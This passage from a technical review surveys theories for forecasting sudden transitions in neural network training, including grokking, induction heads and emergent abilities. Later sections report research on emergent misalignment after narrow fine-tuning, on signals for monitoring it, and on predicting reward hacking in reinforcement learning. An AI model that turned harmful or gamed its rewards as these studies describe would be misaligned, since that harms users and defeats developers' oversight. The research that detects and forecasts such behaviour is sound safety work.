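With n examples, the data can hardly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of settings as good as the best one is therefore proportional to n^(−λ), and each of them has a weight of about e^(−nL), where L is the loss of the solution. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the solution,

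F = nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. As data accumulate, the accuracy term in the free energy grows much faster than the complexity term, so the balance shifts from favoring simpler solutions to favoring more accurate ones.

Take a simple solution A and a more accurate but more complex solution B. Their free energies are equal when

n(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n, or n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

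For a loss gap of 0.01 and a coefficient gap of 5, the right-hand side is 500 and the solution is about 4,170 examples.

| Examples, n | B's advantage in loss, 0.01n | B's extra cost in complexity, 5 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 |

The switch is quick because the posterior depends exponentially on the free energy. B's share of the posterior rises from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the switch to about 9,100 examples.

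### A switch that the formula located

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to calculate the coefficients exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each input. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, the tips of all six form a hexagon.

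The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because three parameters of the ignored input can vary freely in the pentagon but not in the hexagon. The formula also needs a constant for each solution, which Chen and colleagues estimated from the prior. With these constants, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. When they sampled from the posterior for datasets of various sizes, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

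This is an impressive match for a prediction with no fitted constant. However, the prediction depends on the estimated constants, whose theory Chen and colleagues describe as poorly understood. Without them, the predicted switch would move to about 445 examples. In a large network, nobody can list the competing solutions in advance, let alone calculate their losses, coefficients and constants.

### How researchers estimate the coefficient

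For most networks, the volume V(ε) is impossible to calculate, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. Lau and colleagues devised the usual method in 2023. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the parameters close to where they began. If there are many good settings nearby, the loss stays low as the parameters wander. If there are few, it rises. The estimate is

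λ̂ = n × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint) / log n.

With 1,000 examples and an average rise of 0.048, the estimate is 48/6.9, or about 7, the pentagon's theoretical value.

The method needs only training data and the current parameters, so in principle it could supply a warning signal during training. The choice of step size, pull and length of walk can affect the result. Chen and colleagues got negative values for some solutions, which are impossible for a true coefficient, although the order of the solutions was still right.

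In the single-author preprint *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) compared estimates with known coefficients. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were about 12% too low. They were also too low for polynomials, which Lakkapragada attributes to different polynomials behaving identically on the narrow range of inputs. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. More likely, the sampler cannot distinguish a nearly flat direction from a completely flat one. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, a term such as x^1000 has practically no effect, even though it counts fully in the theory.

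### Whether training makes the same switches

Singular learning theory is hard to use for predicting a jump, mainly because it gives a critical number of examples rather than a training time. In a grokking run, the number of examples stays fixed while gradient steps change the parameters. A Bayesian learner with the same examples would already have most of its posterior on the favoured solution, however far that solution is from the starting parameters, but a network has to reach it through gradient steps and may never do so.

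Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a transition in training need not imply one in the posterior, or the reverse. Two solutions may be far apart, or separated by a high ridge in the loss, so that training almost never makes a switch that the posterior makes readily. With the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, they propose only that when training does jump from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size.

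To test this, they trained the six-input network by ordinary mini-batch gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at the levels of solutions they had already classified, including the pentagon. Each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient, as the theory would suggest. They saw eight kinds of switch and found a likely Bayesian counterpart for six. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, whose counterparts would occur at small sample sizes, where the formula is unreliable.

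The agreement does not hold for the best-established switch, from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior makes this switch at about 600 examples, but Chen and colleagues never saw it during training, even with 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

Some networks instead moved from the pentagon to a variant that outputs a small constant for the ignored input. The variant has a loss of 0.0618 and a coefficient of 8.5. With the published constants, the formula gives the variant a lower free energy than the pentagon only above about 1,590 examples. These networks were trained on 1,000 examples, so they moved to a solution with higher free energy. Gradient descent reduced the loss even though the complexity term increased.

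The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy. If the loss falls and the coefficient rises, the equation for the critical sample size nearly always has a solution, as long as the constants are small. Checking for a Bayesian counterpart is then little more than checking that complexity increased. This gives some information about the order in which a network learns solutions, but the counterpart's sample size gives none about the training step at which the change happens.

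### The learning coefficient during grokking

In grokking, the coefficient should fall rather than rise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on small networks, describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising solution with a low one. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' account. In their network, the loss could still fall by enough to outweigh the added complexity. A network that has memorised its data has almost no training loss left to remove, so the λ log n term determines which solution is favoured.

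Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for the coefficient in two-layer networks that square the activity of each hidden neuron. For addition modulo p with K hidden neurons, a typical solution that uses all its neurons independently has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

provided the network is not extremely wide. A solution that uses fewer distinct neurons has a proportionally lower coefficient, under some further assumptions. For a modulus of 97 and 100 neurons, the formula gives 14,500. The free-energy formula is meant for large n, but here the coefficient exceeds the 9,409 entries in the whole addition table, so it is unclear how well the theory's approximation holds.

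If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient has the lower free energy at any reasonable n, so there is no critical sample size. There could be one only if the memorising solution's coefficient grew with the number of examples, as its norm does in the circuit efficiency account.

Cullen and colleagues state that sample size does not stand in for training time. They use singular learning theory to explain which solution is favoured, and optimisation dynamics to explain when training reaches it. They defend the Bayesian view by arguing that gradient descent with small batches and a constant step size often behaves roughly like sampling from a posterior. This defence is weaker for the many grokking experiments that compute each gradient on the whole training set, because there is no noise from sampling batches. In Cullen and colleagues' own experiments,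 the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation and was related to how severe the delay was under different settings.

Lakkapragada used the law for chance escapes over a ridge to hypothesise that the logarithm of the time between memorisation and generalisation is proportional to the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among those, a larger value on the free-energy axis went with a shorter time, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada calls the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis, though the formula as printed would give a positive one. On 60 networks similar to Chen and colleagues', the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged that test inconclusive.

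Even a good fit would have been hard to interpret, because the escape law depends on the height of the ridge between the two valleys, not on the difference in their heights. Lakkapragada names estimating the ridge as the next step. The change in free energy also depends on the coefficient after grokking, so a forecaster could not have calculated it beforehand.

Others use the coefficient to describe a network's development instead of predicting it. The research programme of developmental interpretability divides training into stages and tries to explain what forms in the network during each. Cullen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hoogland and colleagues, who matched changes in the coefficient during the training of small language models to the appearance of new linguistic abilities, and used the coefficient's curves to study when certain circuits start to form.

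### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the two solutions by how far the parameters have moved. A network trains lazily if its parameters w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that its output changes in proportion to their movement:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

A lazy network keeps its random initial features and only changes how it combines them, which is often enough to fit the training data. In rich training, the parameters move far enough to create new features suited to the task. On this account, a network groks when it first finds the best lazy solution, which generalises badly, and then slowly learns better features.

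Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. With α = 100, the parameters need to move only a hundredth as far to produce the same change in the output, so the features barely change. Increasing α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and decreasing it eliminated the delay. The same adjustment almost completely removed grokking from the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, and from the network of Liu and colleagues that had grokked on handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues left the digit network's starting weight norm unchanged. They argue that a large starting norm delays generalisation because it makes training lazy.

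Some of their networks had no weight decay. A two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent on addition modulo 23 grokked while its weight norm was rising, which the contraction law for the delay cannot explain. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between the norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

The account also gives a range of data sizes in which grokking is possible. For a target that is a quadratic function of D inputs, a lazy network needs roughly D²/(2ε) examples, where ε measures how well its starting features suit quadratic targets. A network that learns features needs a number closer to D. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.5, the two numbers are about 10,000 and 100, leaving out constant factors. Below the range, the network never generalises. Above it, even the lazy solution does well on the test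 data, so generalisation isn't delayed.

The fit between the starting features and the task also matters. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and chose labels that matched a network's starting features well, moderately badly or very badly. The first network generalised immediately, the second grokked and the third never generalised. Researchers can calculate this match before training if they have labelled test examples. It could help predict whether a network will grok, but no formula converts it into a number of training steps. Kumar and colleagues state that they have no sharp result for the sample size or training time at which the transition happens.

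Later theory describes the two stages more precisely. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast first phase that converges towards the lazy solution and a slower second phase that leads to the rich one. It adds that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. *Position* (2025), which argues for solving simple layered linear models before more complicated ones, treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. Smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale or larger targets can put the network in the rich regime from the start. For a researcher who only wants to avoid a long plateau, these changes may be more useful than a forecast of when the plateau will end.

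### A first-order transition in the trained network

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) comes closest to describing a phase transition in the physicist's sense. It studies networks trained with added random noise until they reach equilibrium, where their statistical properties no longer change. The control parameters are the number of examples, the noise and the width of the network, not training time.

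They use mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all the other neurons on a given neuron with an average. In the first of two tasks, the network must learn a function of one hidden direction in the inputs, with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. With few examples, the overlaps of all neurons scatter around zero. Past a critical point, some neurons have an overlap close to 1 or −1 while the rest remain near zero. This mixture resembles water droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, every neuron aligns with the hidden direction.

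The first change depends on a single combination of the settings,

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise level and σ_a² a constant that sets the size of the output weights. For the target Rubin and colleagues used, the critical value of u is about 30.2. They trained 200 networks at each scale, the smallest with 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σ_a² = 8/700. For these numbers the formula puts the transition at a noise level of 0.18. In the simulations, the networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level, and the change became sharper as Rubin and colleagues scaled up the networks and data together. At twice the noise, the same formula would require 6,000 examples.

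This is a quantitative prediction of a boundary from the training settings alone, which the circuit efficiency and lazy-to-rich accounts do not provide. However, the theory captures little of grokking's delay, because Rubin and colleagues solve the equations by replacing sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance, although they observed that difference in simulations with finite datasets.

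Their second task, modular addition, uses every pair of numbers for training, so there are no unseen pairs to which a network could generalise late. Solving the equations for a modulus of 401 gives a mixed phase between noise levels of about 0.227 and 0.175. The network's error shrinks by 30% over this range, even though each neuron belongs to one of two distinct groups.

Rubin and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for outlying neurons as a sign that a network is close to grokking. If the aligned neurons also appeared one by one during training, their number might grow before test accuracy changed. The theory does not establish whether this happens, because it describes networks that have already reached equilibrium at each noise level or data size.

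### Ruling out a jump

A boundary in data size can still help a forecaster rule out a jump. If the training set is far below the critical size, a long plateau is no reason to keep waiting for one. The boundary would need a generous margin, because the critical size in the circuit efficiency theory varies between seeds, and the other theories' formulas apply only to simple tasks. Above the boundary, the theories have different implications for how long the jump takes to arrive.

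| Theory | Data size | Timing of the jump | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | A critical size, located by experiment | No formula | Ungrokking, at a size that does not depend on weight decay |
| Singular learning theory (Chen and colleagues) | A critical size for a Bayesian learner, if the losses, coefficients and constants are known | None | Complexity rises as training loss falls in steps |
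| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | A range in which grokking is possible, known up to constant factors for simple targets | Longer delay with a larger output scale or less suitable starting features; no formula | Grokking without weight decay |
| Mean-field theory (Rubin and colleagues) | A threshold that depends on noise and width | None | Two distinct groups of neurons in the mixed phase |

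## Sudden changes while language models are trained

In nearly all the experiments so far, a small network learned one task with a known solution, whereas language models learn many things at once. Developers first train them on billions of words of general text (pretraining), then usually continue with narrower data or with rewards. Sudden changes occur at every stage. Researchers know most about the formation of induction heads and have a formula for when it happens.

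### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if "Marta Kovalenko" has appeared once in a text, a model with induction heads gives "Kovalenko" a higher probability the next time "Marta" appears, even if the name never occurred in its training data.

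This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds a record to each token of the token before it, so "Kovalenko" is marked as following "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", a head in a later layer finds the token marked as following "Marta" and copies it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, in the same window of pretraining in which models develop in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. According to Barez and colleagues, the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in these models. In-context learning improved sharply during this window, but the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

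One-layer models never formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is good evidence that forming induction heads causes in-context learning, and that the network's design affects when it appears. But the researchers located the transition afterwards, from saved checkpoints.

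### A formula for the time of formation

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.263 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616).

B is the batch size, the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. The fit used 35 models, 29 trained by Aoyama and colleagues and six from the published Pythia family.

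They also trained six of their configurations with two further random seeds. The formula compares with the measured times as follows.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Measured updates, typical of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,340 | 970 |
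| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 |

The average error is about 18%, but two of the six predictions are off by more than a third. Runs with different random seeds typically differed by only 2% to 16%, so chance does not explain the largest errors. Part of the error at a batch size of 128 could be measurement error, because the heads formed after about 127 million tokens and the nearest checkpoints were at 100 million and 200 million.

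Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times, but much of this agreement comes from measuring time in tokens instead of updates. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update (B × C), which the forecaster already knows. Across the fitted models, B × C varies about 4,000-fold, while the predicted number of updates varies only about 60-fold. The correlation also covers the models used for the fit. A stricter test, which left out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted their updates, gave an R² between 0.77 and 0.93.

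Model size made no significant difference to the time of the change. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, although the paper describes this as three orders of magnitude. The confidence interval is still consistent with the time changing by a factor of nearly two over that range. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

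Since the formula contains only settings, a researcher can use it before training starts to calculate when the change should happen. That makes it one of the most useful results on timing in language models, but the evidence for it comes from finished runs. Nobody has yet published a prediction for a new run and then trained the model.

### Conditions in the data

Induction heads form only if the text contains enough repetition. To find out how much, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two numbers. P_A is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after the model has seen A followed by B, and P_B is the probability that B comes next. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

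P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378).

B needs to follow about 20% of the time if half of all tokens are such repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. This boundary predicts whether the heads form. In ordinary text, more repetition produced stronger heads, but Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect on when the heads began to form.

Longer contexts make induction heads form earlier in ordinary text, but can make them form later on other tasks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model with three trainable parameters, whose context consists of N pairs of items and labels. The time until the head forms grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples the time. Zucchet and colleagues also found that heads formed later with longer contexts when the task was to recall associated items. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a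 longer context in such a task mainly adds distractors, whereas in ordinary text it adds more tokens per update and more repeated sequences. A forecaster who applied the formula for ordinary text to a recall task could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

### Structure before grammar

A masked language model learns by filling in words missing from a sentence. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues on how such models acquire grammar. During a sharp drop in the loss, some attention heads begin to follow syntactic relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Accuracy on a grammar test improves only later. Suppressing this attention structure delayed the grammatical ability, which suggests that the model relies on the structure to develop the ability.

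The first event could in principle serve as a warning of the second. Linguists already know the relevant relations, so a researcher can look for them at any checkpoint, whereas finding the key frequencies in modular addition requires a finished model. But a forecaster would also need to know how long the ability takes to follow, and how often the structure forms without it. The loss drops at the same time as the first event and is much easier to record, so a forecast based on attention heads would have to do better than one based on the loss alone.

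Other abilities develop in a similar order. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before factual knowledge improved rapidly. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, the attention pattern of induction heads changed shortly before the models became more accurate at completing repeated sequences. In each case, researchers worked out the order and lead time only after training, from saved checkpoints.

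### Many small transitions in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a published language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and samples of training text from four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. OLMoE's training went through its data only about once, so the usual definition of grokking did not apply. Instead, they counted a text as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by accuracy on standard benchmarks, after briefly training each checkpoint to follow instructions.

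The model memorised different texts at different times. In each domain, benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a certain number of texts. This number was much higher for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. Groups of texts that the model memorised later tended to have longer delays before accuracy improved on related questions. The average over all the data therefore combines many transitions that happen at different times.

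Some of the sharpness comes from how Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions. Each group contains the questions that the model answered correctly every time from a given checkpoint onwards. The model therefore got every question in the group wrong at the preceding checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump. The delays are more informative, though they depend on how the researchers matched groups of questions to groups of texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has not yet seen reflects what it learned from other text, which earlier work might have counted as generalisation.

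They then looked for internal measures that could track the change without benchmark tests. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. After the training loss had levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes through the experts, and each text's route changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy in all four domains, with coefficients above 0.92 in magnitude.

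However, Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from very few checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its steady rise. For mathematics, the published rank correlations are exactly the values that four checkpoints with one tie would give. The routing measures may be a way to monitor progress already under way with little compute, but these results provide no evidence that they can be used to predict it.

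Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues, who followed the loss on a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The loss on some individual tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across runs. This suggests that a researcher could forecast these changes without a theory, by recording when each one happens in one run and expecting it at the same point in the next. The forecast would require a comparable earlier run, and Barez and colleagues note that a few runs differ substantially from the rest.

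### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It is an important test for forecasting because a developer who trains a model on a narrow task may not think to check its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

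Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition during this kind of training. They used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small added component made from two vectors. To find sudden turns in the path of such a vector v, they compared the directions to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later:

cosine similarity between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

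The measure is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it turns back on itself. It can be computed for a given step only five steps later, so it could at best detect a turn soon after it happened. It could forecast a change in behaviour only if the turn reliably came before that change.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this result on a model with 14 billion parameters, mainly using risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at about step 200, but they found no correlation between the spike and the misalignment rate. When they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Their comparison is also inconclusive, because the spike they describe comes from a model with a rank-1 adapter and the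 misalignment rates come from a model with larger adapters.

Rao and colleagues also found a sudden change in behaviour that was misleading, because the safe answers used in training were much longer than the risky ones. Training on only 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further risky training then failed to misalign it. When they made the answers similar in length, they could misalign the model again. A warning signal calibrated on the first experiment might have detected a change in the length of the training answers rather than a change in alignment.

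*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers more promising evidence of an early internal sign. It describes a feature (a pattern in the model's internal activity) associated with misaligned personas. When researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, this feature was already active at 5% incorrect data, a level at which behavioural tests showed no misalignment. The feature therefore appears at a lower share of incorrect data than misaligned behaviour does, but the experiment does not show that it appears earlier in a training run. A developer could use it to check a model for contaminated training data, but not to predict the step at which misalignment will begin.

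A developer who can test a model frequently during training may not need to forecast sudden changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned for 40 steps, with a checkpoint saved every five steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the intended task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop at the first sign of misalignment and go back one checkpoint, keeping most of what the model had learned of the task. However, the 93% figure leaves out runs that never became misaligned, so near-complete learning of the task has not yet been tested as a warning sign.

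### Changes during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems trained in this way: a random walk on a graph with adjustable probabilities, a transformer with about 14,000 parameters that solved a sliding puzzle, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, the reward at first rose quickly while the solutions became shorter, then rose slowly while they became longer again.

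The fast change comes first here, so there is no initial plateau whose end a forecaster could predict. To study the switch between the two stages, Hu and colleagues calculated a compression ratio for the puzzle transformer:

R = 1 − (number of distinct states / number of decision points in use).

Two decision points count as the same state if the model behaves almost identically after either one. The ratio starts close to 1, because an untrained model behaves much the same everywhere. It falls as the model learns to treat positions differently, then rises to between 0.65 and 0.91 as the solutions to different problems begin to share steps.

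The ratio resembles an order parameter for the two stages, but it takes similar values before training and late in training, so a forecaster cannot tell from a single measurement which stage the model is in. Calculating it also requires following every possible continuation, which is feasible for a puzzle with 120 positions but not for a language model. Hu and colleagues tracked the ratio during training but did not use it to predict the switch. They also note that the learning curves can look quite different with another starting model or number of problems.

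They did find that a brief period of supervised fine-tuning improved the language model if it came when competing solution paths interfered with one another most. The same fine-tuning at a later stage made the model forget what it had learned. Reliably predicting the right moment would therefore help even developers who are not looking for dangerous abilities.

Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Abahana and colleagues tried to predict reward hacking, where a model finds a way to earn high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. They used measurements from earlier in training, including the diversity of the model's outputs and how far its behaviour had drifted. The prediction had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would rank a case that leads to reward hacking above one that does not about 82% of the time. Unlike most signals in this area, it gives advance warning,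 but it estimates only the risk of reward hacking, not when it will start.

### Why these changes are harder to forecast

Several abilities can begin to develop at the same stage of training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and heads that follow syntax can both form in the same window, so either could set off an alarm that responds to general changes in attention patterns.

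The grokking formulas also lack a clear starting point in pretraining. They count steps from the point when a network has memorised its training set, but a model that sees most texts only once never memorises its data as a whole. Each new batch works much like test data, so there is no large gap between training and test loss to show that generalisation is still to come.

Checkpoints are often too far apart for researchers to study early changes. The first regular checkpoint of the OLMo language models comes after 1,000 steps. By then, according to Aoyama and colleagues, the model has seen 4 billion tokens and has probably already formed its induction heads. They found only one published model family, Pythia, with early enough checkpoints. If a warning and the change it warns of both fall between two checkpoints, researchers can't measure the lead time or even tell which came first.

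Researchers do not agree on what to predict for misalignment. Rao and colleagues used another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Because of this cutoff, a steady fall in the scores could look like a sudden rise in the misalignment rate, much like the jumps Schaeffer and colleagues attributed to the choice of metric.

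Small tests also make forecasts harder to check. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer each and treats a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the answers are misaligned, which means at least five when all 72 are included. The paper puts the start of noticeable misalignment at about 8%. If the true rate were 8% and the answers were independent, the test would miss it about three times in ten. The recorded onset could then come one or more checkpoints late, making a correct forecast of the true onset look wrong.

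In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a better estimate of the overall rate would not be enough to predict what a model will do. Domingues and colleagues also point out that the rates in most earlier studies depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so two groups could assign different onset dates to the same training run.

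## Predicting jumps in large models from smaller ones

Most of the jumps described so far happen while a single model trains. Emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, appear when researchers compare finished models that differ in parameter count or training computation. Forecasters use the small models to predict what a larger one, perhaps not yet trained, will be able to do.

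Jumps during training and jumps with model size can occur separately. An ability may develop gradually during training in every model that acquires it and still rise steeply with size, because small models never acquire it. Size may also have little effect on when a jump happens during training. Doubling the width of Kataria's networks made them grok only about 17% sooner, and model size did not significantly affect when induction heads formed.

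### Emergent abilities and what became of the examples

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3, for example, started to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² floating-point operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with between 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ did much better.

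A smaller model's failure can be misleading about what a larger one will do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but PaLM, a later model of the same general design with three times as many parameters, did better than chance.

The model sizes in these examples soon stopped being a guide to performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists MMLU scores for dozens of public models, including the following.

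| Model | Parameters | Training computation (FLOPs) | MMLU accuracy (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 39% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 44% |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 7 × 10²² | 27% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 31% |

BLOOM used over 50 times as much computation as the small Qwen model and scored lower. Some of the small models' advantage may be misleading. Phi learned partly from text generated by other models, which took computation that the table leaves out, and test questions may have leaked into training data. Even so, neither size nor computation alone determines when a model does better than guessing on MMLU. Wei and colleagues had expected better data to lower the thresholds. Their more lasting observation is that models trained in a similar way can stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve quickly.

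They also found that the loss on six emergent tasks was already improving in models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, and found that MMLU accuracy starts to rise at a loss of about 2.2. They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and trained 28 smaller ones from scratch. On 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A large model partway through training therefore performs like a smaller finished model with the same loss. This connects jumps during training with jumps across model sizes, because a single model reaches the loss threshold at a certain training step, and a series of finished models reaches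 it at a certain size.

Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, so a developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears can estimate which planned models will reach it, and roughly when during training.

The threshold is hard to find in advance. Performance on eight of the 12 sets improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The shared threshold is less surprising because the four sets are two pairs of similar tests. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on them, so a forecaster with only those models could not have known whether the threshold was at 2.2 or 1.9, or whether there was one.

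Du and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot reveal every new ability. They describe thresholds that some of their models had already crossed and make no forecast that could be scored. The value of 2.2 applies only to their own training text, model design and way of splitting text into tokens.

### Measuring very small success rates

A score of zero may only mean that the model had too few attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced PassUntil, in which a model generates random answers to a question until r of them are right. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most about 100,000 attempts. With r = 1, a success on attempt 20,000 gives an estimate of 0.005%. One such estimate is very rough, but the average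 over many questions is more reliable.

To extrapolate, they assume that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. A token's probability is e raised to minus its loss, so multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives a success rate of

P = e^(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are constants to fit. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 100. Then −ln P falls from 11.5 to 4.6, which is a factor of 0.4. Two more tenfold increases in size bring it to 1.84 and 0.74, for success rates of 16% and 48%. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the two smaller models would score about 0 and 1, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly at 10 billion parameters.

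Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest, which had 2.4 billion. They fitted either one curve to the average success rate or a separate curve to each question. The errors below are relative to the actual rate.

| Task | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
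|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, series 1 | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, series 2 | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
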